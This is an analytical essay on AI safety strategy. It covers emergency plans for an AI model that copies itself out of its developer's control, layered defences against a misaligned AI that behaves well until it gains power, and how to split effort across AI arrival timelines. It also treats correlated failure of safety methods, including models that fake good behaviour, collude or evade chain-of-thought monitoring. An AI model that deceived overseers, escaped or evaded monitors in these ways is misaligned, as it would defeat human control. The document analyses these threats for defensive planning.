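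Mengesha proposes preparing for cases where prevention fails. Even prevention that stops 99% of dangerous incidents will probably let one through eventually. If 100 incidents each have an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Yet AI companies' safety policies concentrate on tests and release decisions, and companies, cloud providers and governments have not agreed on how they would respond together to an incident.

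Even if prevention is the most valuable policy overall, the next unit of money may be better spent elsewhere. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and prevention has already cut its probability from 10% to 2%, which saves 80 units on average. One more unit spent on prevention might lower the probability to 1.9%, saving 1 unit on average. The same unit spent on joint emergency plans might reduce the damage by a tenth, which would cut the remaining expected loss of 20 units by 2.

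But emergency plans reduce only damage that people survive and can respond to. If such damage is a share *s* of the expected loss, the plans save 2*s*, so prevention saves more when *s* is below one half. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from extinction should therefore still put the next unit into prevention. Mengesha's two claims are compatible, but whether the second applies to existential risk depends on which disasters people consider likely.

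To improve joint responses, Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for the same scenario, and a public authority would look for gaps. In one scenario, an AI model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. The developer might plan to wait for a government order, while the government plans to wait for the developer's diagnosis. Comparing the plans would reveal this conflict before it caused a delay. Companies could file plans they don't intend to follow, so Mengesha suggests making them post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

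### When the AI itself is the adversary

Toner says that the argument for adaptation buffers does not cover AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary defences would help here too. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that interpreted orders too literally would fail early. Financial controls and safety regulations would still apply to whatever the AI tried to do. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, partly because developers can inspect a model's internal workings.

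This argument works well against the danger of a clumsy AI, but it is much weaker against an AI that behaves well until it has enough power, because that AI would pass the early trials. The argument then depends on detection improving at least as fast as deception, which is another forecast.

A misaligned AI also removes the adaptation buffer that defenders have against criminals, who may have to wait months for an open model. The misaligned AI could be the developer's newest system and act before its release. Defenders' own security tools might run on copies of the same model.

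| Defence | Against a criminal using AI | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically verified software | Stops the attacks that the proof covers | Stops the same attacks, but the AI could deceive staff instead |
| Clean air and protective equipment | Slow the spread of a disease | Work equally well against the same disease, but the AI could choose another weapon |
| AI systems that look for intruders | Work well if the defender has the better model | May fail if they share the adversary's goals or weaknesses |
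| Manual controls for power and water | Speed up recovery | Help if people can still shut the AI down |
| Strong security for model weights | Prevents theft | May stop the AI from copying itself elsewhere |
| Open release of capable models | Helps more defenders | Creates more systems that could escape control |

Physical defences and proofs hold up best because they do not depend on outthinking the adversary.

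Layered defences also protect less against a stronger attacker. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent defences has about a 3% chance of getting past them all. If three of the defences run on copies of the misaligned AI and let it through, the chance rises to 25%. If all five are independent but the AI is capable enough to beat each one 90% of the time, the chance is 59%. Resilience could therefore do a lot to contain a weak escaped system, like the one in Mengesha's scenario, but much less to contain an AI that could defeat most human defences.

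The case for restriction is stronger here because it targets frontier AI. Toner notes that export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit who can build a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands. Fewer developers would be easier to monitor and might more easily agree to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor object that concentrating AI in a few companies would leave few researchers with the deep access that safety work requires and make many products depend on the same models.

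Suppose that limiting the number of frontier developers does 5 units of harm, and that losing control of AI would do 1,000. If the limit removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of losing control is 5 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned groups put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% and 20% respectively, so they would probably disagree about whether to impose the limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that concentration makes AI less safe, the limit removes none of the risk, and no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

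## Dividing safety effort between early and late arrival of powerful AI

People who want to reduce AI risk have to decide how to divide their effort between work that gets results quickly and work that takes longer. A law limiting who may develop frontier AI could pass within a year or two, while a new field of safety research might take a decade to produce much. The decision would be easier if they knew when powerful AI would arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks they should plan for many possible arrival dates instead of trying to pick one.

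### The case for broad timelines

Ord makes this argument in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

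Experts from several fields have seen the same evidence and still disagree, so anyone who forecasts a narrow range of dates must assume that nearly all the experts outside that range are wrong. Individual experts' forecasts are also wide. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord calculated that this forecast implied a 28% chance of it happening in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

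Ord warns that a minister might treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares such a minister to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, because Ord expects them to agree only once powerful AI is almost here.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but it doesn't show that every expert deserves equal weight. Nearly all the predictions Todd checked underestimated how fast AI would progress, so a broad forecast can still reasonably lean towards early dates.

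### Hedging and betting

Hedging against early arrival means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared then. If that probability is 20%, putting 35% of all effort into early arrival would be a hedge, while putting in 95% would be a bet that treats later arrival as though it hardly matters. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging, though he is not sure.

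A bet on early arrival would starve slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In general, if *P* is the probability that powerful AI arrives before a slow project pays off, the project beats a quick one when it would do more than

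1 ÷ (1 − *P*)

times as much good. With Ord's 20%, it needs to do only 1.25 times as much. Many slow projects could pass this test easily because they grow. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it.

Ord acknowledges that quick work has another advantage. An extra person may matter more now because few people work on AI safety compared with the number likely to do so later. If that doubles the value of quick work, the slow project has to do 2.5 times as much good instead of 1.25 times. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after taking these considerations into account.

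Slow projects also have to suit conditions that differ from today's. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late arrival to depend less on today's leaders and to avoid predictions that would discredit them if nothing happens for ten years.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

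Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is not quite the event Ord describes, since such AI might take years to transform the world. But suppose someone concludes from it that powerful AI has a 65% chance of arriving within five years. A five-year project would then keep only 35% of its value, so it would have to do 2.9 times as much good as a quick one to be worth choosing. Few books would do that much good, but a new research field might. Someone who agrees with Ege Erdil that full automation is probably more than a decade away would hardly need to change their plans.

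Forecasts can also reverse before anyone finishes acting on them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video early in the year about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was moving the other way. A funder that followed both changes might have closed its short-term projects in January and tried to rehire the same people in the summer.

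Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the attention to when powerful AI will arrive is mostly a distraction. Her *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) argues that most forecast updates make no difference to people with a strong intervention. Hers is an indefinite pause on developing frontier models. She is right that a campaigner who would demand a pause under any forecast can ignore small changes, but a donor choosing between her campaign and a ten-year research programme needs to consider them, because the forecast affects how the two compare.

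### Deriving the split

Suppose effort aimed at early arrival helps only if powerful AI comes early, and effort aimed at late arrival helps only if it comes late. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival, and let *a* and *b* measure how much effort matters in the early and late scenarios. If *s* is the share of effort aimed at early arrival, and returns grow with the logarithm of effort, the expected benefit is

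*p* × *a* × ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *b* × ln(1 − *s*).

At the best split, moving a little effort from one scenario to the other no longer helps. This happens when *pa* ÷ *s* equals (1 − *p*)*b* ÷ (1 − *s*), which gives

*s* = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Each scenario's share of the effort should be proportional to its weight, which is its probability multiplied by how much effort matters there. If early arrival has a 25% chance and effort matters three times as much in that case, the weights are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for early arrival and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for late arrival, so the effort should be split evenly.

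Logarithmic returns mean that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that this is a reasonable assumption when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a safety problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 has the same effect but takes a hundred times as much extra work.

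If returns diminish more slowly, the best split is more lopsided. When the benefit is proportional to effort raised to a power *r* below 1, the best ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the weights raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). The table applies this to weights of 2 to 1 in favour of early arrival.

| Returns to effort | What doubling the effort does | Best split, early/late |
|---|---|---|
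| Logarithmic | Adds a fixed amount | 67/33 |
| Effort to the power 0.3 | Raises the benefit by 23% | 73/27 |
| Square root | Raises the benefit by 41% | 80/20 |
| Constant | Doubles the benefit | 100/0 |

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that research grows with spending raised to the power of 0.3. That figure is a guess, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different assumption about returns could substantially change the conclusions of his own models.

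The logarithmic formula also assigns some effort to every scenario, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A scenario with 1% of the weight always gets 1% of the effort, even if that is only half a researcher's time, which can achieve nothing on its own.

With logarithmic returns, moderate mistakes in the split do little harm. An even split is as bad as losing about 6% of the budget if the right split is 67/33, and 31% if the right split is 90/10. A heavy bet can do more harm. If the right split is even, putting 95% into early arrival is as bad as losing 56% of the budget. This is a good reason to hedge when the weights are uncertain.

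### The forecasts hidden in a split

Anyone who divides their effort is acting as if they had made certain forecasts, even if they haven't. Applying the formula to the split reveals these forecasts. The table shows the probability of early arrival at which each split would be best, assuming logarithmic returns.

| Share aimed at early arrival | If effort matters three times as much in late arrival | If it matters equally | If it matters three times as much in early arrival |
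|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 92% | 80% | 57% |

An even split between early and late arrival is best only if the two weights are equal, for example if early arrival has a 25% chance and effort matters three times as much in that case. A funder who thinks the chance is 5% and that effort matters equally in both cases should not split evenly, even if doing so seems like a modest way to avoid forecasting.

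An even split also depends on how the funder defines the scenarios. With two scenarios, arrival before 2030 and arrival after, the early scenario gets half of the effort. If the funder divides the later period at 2040, there are three scenarios and the early one gets only a third, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Stating the weights is more honest, and it lets a reader who disagrees say which number is wrong. *Timelines to what?*, a newsletter post from the large grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives 44% of the weight to the years before 2029, 24% to 2029–2032, 19% to 2033–2036 and 13% to later years. These weights already include how much effort matters in each period, so under logarithmic returns they are also the best shares of effort. Under square-root returns, the share for the years before 2029 would rise to 64%.

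The formula divides all the effort that the scenarios will ever receive, including future effort. Suppose the weights are equal and the community has 100 units to spend today. If powerful AI comes late, other people will have added 60 units of work on that scenario by then. If it comes early, they will have added none. The total is 160, so each scenario should get 80, and today's effort should be split 80/20 in favour of early arrival. People often say that effort matters more in early arrival because fewer people will have time to help. They should count that advantage either in the weights or in the future effort, because counting it in both would favour early arrival too heavily for the split to work as a hedge.

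### How much effort matters in each scenario

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate how much safety effort can achieve if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Early arrival leaves fewer people working on the problem and probably brings a higher risk of AI takeover, so there is more risk to remove. Late arrival gives people time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem better.

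MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They each estimated the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing power, and multiplied those chances together. A future without AI takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, depending on whose estimates are used. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

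They conclude that researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. Donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to use large sums well. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on even later dates.

The estimates are fragile, and MacAskill and Taylor say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. But their point that different resources have different weights doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose powerful AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and that effort aimed at early arrival matters three times as much as effort aimed at late arrival for researchers, but only half as much for donors. Researchers as a group should then split their time evenly between the two, while donors should put only 14% of their money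 into early arrival.

### Earlier models of when to act

In 2014, many experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked what people should do during such a long wait. He called one problem "nearsightedness", because people can't see clearly what a distant threat will look like. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that companies had built another. Ord thought research that specific might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

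Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing a movement's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort, and people trained earlier have longer to use their skills. Recruitment can compound, so Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra staff cannot make up for a late start. Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on planning, training and growth, and leave most specific research until later.

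A year later, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this plan could fail badly if AI came early. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 22% as likely as late arrival, and that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival. They expected the late scenario to receive ten times as much work in total. On these estimates, an extra unit of effort on early arrival was worth about 3.3 times as much as one on late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

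Under the allocation formula, these estimates imply a 25/75 split of all effort, past and future, between early and late arrival, while the researchers expected about 9/91. But the individual estimates varied enormously. Combining the lowest figure for each quantity gives a ratio of 0.12 instead of 3.3, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which today's work attracts more work later, and found that an extra unit of effort on late arrival was then about 1.5 times as valuable as one on early arrival. He concluded only that neither scenario was worth vastly more than the other, and that people might be neglecting early arrival. Since then, many forecasters have moved their dates into what he called the early period, which ends in 2035, and this supports his warning.

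Cook and Corlouer studied money instead of labour. In their model, a donor can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, or invest the money to spend later. Research and influence make society better prepared. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They used a computer to search for the spending plan that gives the best chance of success over all possible arrival dates.

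In most of their cases, the best plan spent between 5% and 35% of the donor's capital each year in the 2020s. They thought AI safety donors were spending at most 3% a year. The highest figure came from assuming a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% a year afterwards.

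The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits spending only about five minutes on some of them. It also largely leaves out safety research that other people pay for, and assumes that spending cannot delay AI. More than half of the likely donors' wealth that Cook counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model's publication. That loss is another reason to spend sooner, since money that a donor plans to give in 2040 may not exist by then.

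A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), tested how much a better forecast would help a donor choosing between median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. Changing the probability assigned to the earlier forecast by less than 10 percentage points made little or no difference, but a donor who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could improve the chance of success by roughly 20–40% by switching to the right one. In this model, avoiding overconfidence therefore helps more than refining a forecast that is already broad.

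### Whether an altruist should diversify

Investors spread their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. An altruist has no obvious reason to share this caution. If one plan prevents more catastrophes on average, choosing a weaker plan to feel safer exposes everyone else to more risk. Ord accepts that he would be "kicking [himself]" if AI arrived before his book did, but that doesn't make writing the book a mistake.

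This objection doesn't apply to the allocation formula, because the formula doesn't assume any dislike of risk. It maximises the average benefit, and it spreads effort only because each additional unit does less good than the one before. Where returns are constant, it allocates all of the altruist's effort to the scenario with the higher weight.

Returns can even increase for a while, as they do on the steep part of Cook and Corlouer's curve. Suppose a community has 100 units of effort, and effort on a scenario makes no difference until it reaches 60 units. An even split would achieve nothing, so the community should choose one scenario and give it at least 60 units. Cook and Corlouer find some cases in which a donor who expects powerful AI soon should still save for later, because the chance of success is very low in the short term and becomes much easier to raise after years of preparation.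 Such cases are uncommon in their model, but they show that spreading effort is not always the cautious choice.

### Specialists in a diversified community

One person is usually too small a part of the field for their own returns to diminish much. Suppose the best split of 1,000 equally able researchers is even, but 600 are preparing for early arrival and 400 for late arrival. If returns are logarithmic, one more person does 1.5 times as much good (600 ÷ 400) preparing for late arrival. A researcher choosing between them should therefore work on late arrival full time instead of dividing the week in half.

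People also have different skills and positions. A government adviser might make 4 units of progress a year working on early arrival or 1 working on late arrival, while a student might do the reverse. If both split their time evenly, together they produce 2.5 units a year for each scenario, but if each works only on the scenario they are better suited to, they produce 4 for each. Delaney therefore suggests in *What timelines to act on* that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should focus more on very early arrival, and school pupils more on later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

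Specialists can balance one another only if they know what the others are doing, and nobody has a full count of how many people work on each scenario. Ord suspects that the AI safety community puts too much into early arrival, while the post from Coefficient Giving expresses doubt that the field is especially far from the right split. If 700 of the 1,000 researchers worked on early arrival, 200 of them should move to late arrival. But if 400 read the same advice and moved, the field would be just as unbalanced in the other direction.

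Counting is also difficult because many projects help in both scenarios. Better security for model weights is useful this year and in 2040, and Forethought notes that researchers who prepare for early arrival can turn to other problems if it doesn't happen. Suppose the two scenarios have equal weight, and a quarter of all early work also helps with late arrival, but late work doesn't help with early arrival. The best split then changes from 50/50 to 67/33 in favor of early arrival. If half of the early work carries over, all the effort should go to early arrival, because late arrival still benefits from half of it.

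The whole disagreement over the field's balance may therefore depend on how much of the work aimed at early arrival would still be useful if powerful AI came later, which no one seems to have measured. Someone could survey researchers on when they expect their projects to become useful and how useful the results would be if powerful AI came much later. This would be cheaper than another forecast of the arrival date, and donors could use the answers to see where the next researcher is most needed.

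## Diversifying across safety methods, and barbell allocations

A donor who has decided how much to spend on preparing for the early or late arrival of advanced AI still has to choose among methods, such as safer training, tools for reading a model's internal activity, or monitoring its behavior. Nobody knows which of these will work on AI much more capable than today's. People who fund AI safety often reason like investors who buy shares in many companies because they can't predict which will do well.

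### From shares to safeguards

Diversification works in finance because investments rarely all do badly at once. Suppose an investor splits some money evenly between two shares, and the yearly return on each has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20%. If ρ is the correlation between the two returns, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

20% × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

This is 14% if the returns are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 19% if ρ is 0.8. If the shares always move together (ρ = 1), it is still 20%, so buying the second share has not reduced the risk.

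The calculation needs an estimate of the correlation. Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, argue that correlations between investments are too unstable to measure precisely. Investors at least have decades of prices to study, while safety researchers have no record of how their methods fail together on AI that could cause a catastrophe.

A portfolio of shares earns the average of its returns, but a single working safeguard can stop an attack if the attacker has to get past all of them. Diversification can therefore be far more powerful for safety than for savings, but only where the safeguards protect the same route. A filter on a chatbot's answers, for example, doesn't protect against theft of the model's weights. If three safeguards on the same route each fail 10% of the time, independently, an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time. If each protects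 a different route, an attacker who can try all three succeeds 27% of the time.

The methods also must not undermine one another. Buying a bond doesn't reduce the dividend on a share, but Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that work that helps under one idea of alignment can do harm under another. For example, a model that always obeys its operator is easier to correct but also more useful to an operator who wants to seize power.

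### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

The figure of 0.1% depends entirely on independence. Suppose instead that some shared cause defeats all three safeguards 5% of the time, and that each still fails 10% of the time overall. When the shared cause is absent, each fails (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%,

which is fifty times higher than before. Tests of each safeguard on its own would give the same 10% in both cases, so they could not reveal the difference.

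| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a shared cause that defeats all of them 5% of the time | 5.01% |
| Four, with the same shared cause | 5.00% |
| Three with the shared cause, plus an independent one that fails 30% of the time | 1.5% |
| Three, with the shared cause reduced to 1% of the time | 1.1% |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness as the others adds almost nothing. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails on generative AI, proves more generally that adding layers cannot bring the guaranteed chance of joint failure below the probability of the shared cause. But a safeguard that doesn't share the weakness cuts the chance of joint failure by more than two thirds, even if it fails three times as often as the others. A funder who ranked safeguards by their individual failure rates would reject this one, although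 it is more useful than another safeguard with the shared weakness.

### Evidence of shared failures

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. They checked seven methods against seven conditions, reasoning from how each method works and from earlier research. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory.

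The conditions are:

- developers are unwilling to accept the method's cost, such as a less capable model
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
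- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. The first rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, the second uses ratings from another AI, and the third, "weak-to-strong generalisation", uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that these three share almost all their weaknesses. Two other methods fail under different conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive one. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. The results below apply Dung and Mai's ratings to combinations of methods.

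| Methods used together | Conditions that threaten every method in the group |
|---|---|
| Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong | Five: extreme or sudden progress, early deception, misbehaviour from narrow training, answers that are hard to check, poor carry-over |
| The same three plus representation engineering | Two: early deception, poor carry-over |
| Debate plus representation engineering | One: poor carry-over |

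Two well-chosen methods therefore cover more than the three cheap ones, if they can work together, which Dung and Mai say nobody has established. But counting conditions treats them all as equally likely, and one likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones. A method may also still work under a condition that threatens it. Some of the ratings are doubtful. The paper's summary table rules out deception and collusion as problems for another method, iterated amplification, while the text says the method may be prone to both.

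Related experiments in software also find shared failures. In 1986, researchers had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so using a different AI model or programming language did not remove them.

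Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. The experiment shows that imperfect diversification is worth having, but that assuming independence can overstate its benefit more than a hundredfold.

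AI models increasingly check one another's work, so the errors they share matter for safety. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a finance paper, warns that if 21 AI agents for building investment portfolios all use one model, their apparent diversification may be "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several companies, along with conventional software. Using models from several companies may not help much, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors are of similar size, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32% at 0.2.

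The problem may grow as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. An AI that writes a program, another that reviews it and a third that attacks it could all miss the same flaw.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards for language models and found that the safeguards' failures were not independent and that separate tests understated how often the combined system failed. Companies increasingly rely on such layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes layering as a core principle of risk management, but reports that attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate.

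None of these experiments measures the probability that safety methods will fail together in a future AI that is trying to evade control. A funder who diversifies can avoid predicting which method will work, but must instead predict whether the methods will fail together.

### How funders and laboratories spread their research

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, publishes totals but no full breakdown by method. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts funding for technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for work on controlling models that may be misaligned; and $68 million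 over three years for Epoch AI. These three add up to about $300 million, so a substantial part of the money goes to a few large grants.

An older breakdown also suggests that the funding is concentrated. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects facts about the field, quotes an analysis which found that 68% of the funder's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That analysis evidently used a much narrower category than the $168 million total, so the percentage may not hold for all the spending. Evaluations also differ from safeguards in that they can reveal a danger but don't remove it.

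The British government's Alignment Project spreads its money more widely. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme raised £27 million and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One project is developing "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Economists on another project are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million, reports that projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI had promised another round for the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

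Sixty projects in different fields can still fail together if they rely on the same assumption. Suppose ten projects each have a 10% chance of producing a safeguard that works on much more capable AI. If they are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But suppose they all assume that a model's internal activity reveals its intentions, and that this is 20% likely to be true. If each project succeeds half the time when the assumption is true and never when it is false, each still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 20%. A funder can look for such assumptions by asking each applicant what single discovery would make the project worthless.

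Google DeepMind's main team for existential risk from AI works in several areas, including monitoring, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), debate, evaluations and making current Gemini models safer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes these areas but doesn't give budgets or staff numbers. Much of the team's monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and could fail together if that reasoning stopped being informative. In that case, the team expects to rely next on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should work even if the model is misaligned.

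That failure may already be starting. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Two companies that rely on written reasoning could therefore lose the same safeguard at about the same time.

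Companies can also abandon the same long-term bet. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering models and turned to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Anthropic's team moved from trying to understand models fully towards work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Each decision is reasonable, since Google DeepMind had mostly negative results from one of its main tools and both companies need to investigate misbehaviour now. But together they leave fewer people trying to explain fully how models work.

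Companies have reasons to neglect some methods altogether. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, and identified two more on which the companies had published nothing. Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to avoid methods, such as Scientist AI, that would make their models less competitive, and suggest that publicly funded projects take these on. A government or donor who wants a diversified field should therefore check which methods companies neglect before copying their priorities.

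### Taleb's barbell

A barbell is a different way to spread money under uncertainty. Geman and colleagues define it as putting part of a portfolio into the most conservative holdings and the rest into very risky ones. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes it as maximal certainty on one side and maximal uncertainty on the other. An ordinary diversified portfolio holds many medium-risk assets and depends on estimates of how they move together. If those estimates are wrong, the investor can lose far more than expected.

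An investor with $80 in cash and $20 in start-ups can lose at most $20, even if the start-ups all fail together, and can work this out without a model of the market. The investor still needs a rough estimate of the possible gains to decide whether the start-ups are worth buying, but a wrong estimate cannot cause ruin.

This works only if the safe part caps the total loss, so the cash must keep its value and the risky part must not be able to lose more than the investor put in. If the investor borrows another $40 against the $20, buys $60 of shares and the shares become worthless, the investor loses $60 rather than $20.

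### A barbell for AI safety

In AI safety, the conservative side could be cheap, well-tested safeguards, such as strict access controls, activity logs and screening of dangerous requests. The risky side could be research projects that will probably fail but would greatly reduce the danger if they succeeded. A company with a safety budget of 100 units might spend 90 on the safeguards and split the other 10 among ten such projects.

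Hardly anyone has proposed a barbell allocation for AI. Taleb and his co-authors developed the barbell for investments, and none of the funders and laboratories above describes its spending that way. Some AI safety researchers favour trying many neglected ideas at once, which corresponds only to the risky half of a barbell.

The comparison holds best for the research. If all ten projects fail, the company loses 10 units, and it can test a new idea in the laboratory before relying on it. But some projects could do more harm than the loss of their budgets. Safety research can also help people build more capable AI, and Dung and Mai worry that combining representation engineering with training could teach models to deceive more effectively instead of making them honest.

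There is less reason to leave out medium-risk safety research. Taleb avoids medium-risk investments because their hidden risks could ruin an investor who has put a fortune into them. A research project with moderate prospects, like a long shot, can usually lose only its budget. Debate and representation engineering are neither proven safeguards nor extreme long shots, so a strict barbell could exclude the pair that covers most of Dung and Mai's conditions.

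The comparison fails on the conservative side. Geman and colleagues can treat cash as riskless because they measure gains and losses in it, but no AI safeguard is safe by definition. Even Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that the company missed for eleven months. Safeguards that need few resources may also share a weakness, as the three low-resource training methods do, so holding several of them doesn't limit the possible loss.

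The possible loss is also far larger than the budget. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and the 90 units spent on safeguards leave a 2% chance of one. The expected loss is then 200 units, twice the budget, and the worst case is 100 times the budget. The nearest equivalent to cash is an exposure limit, but these limits do little against a loss of control.

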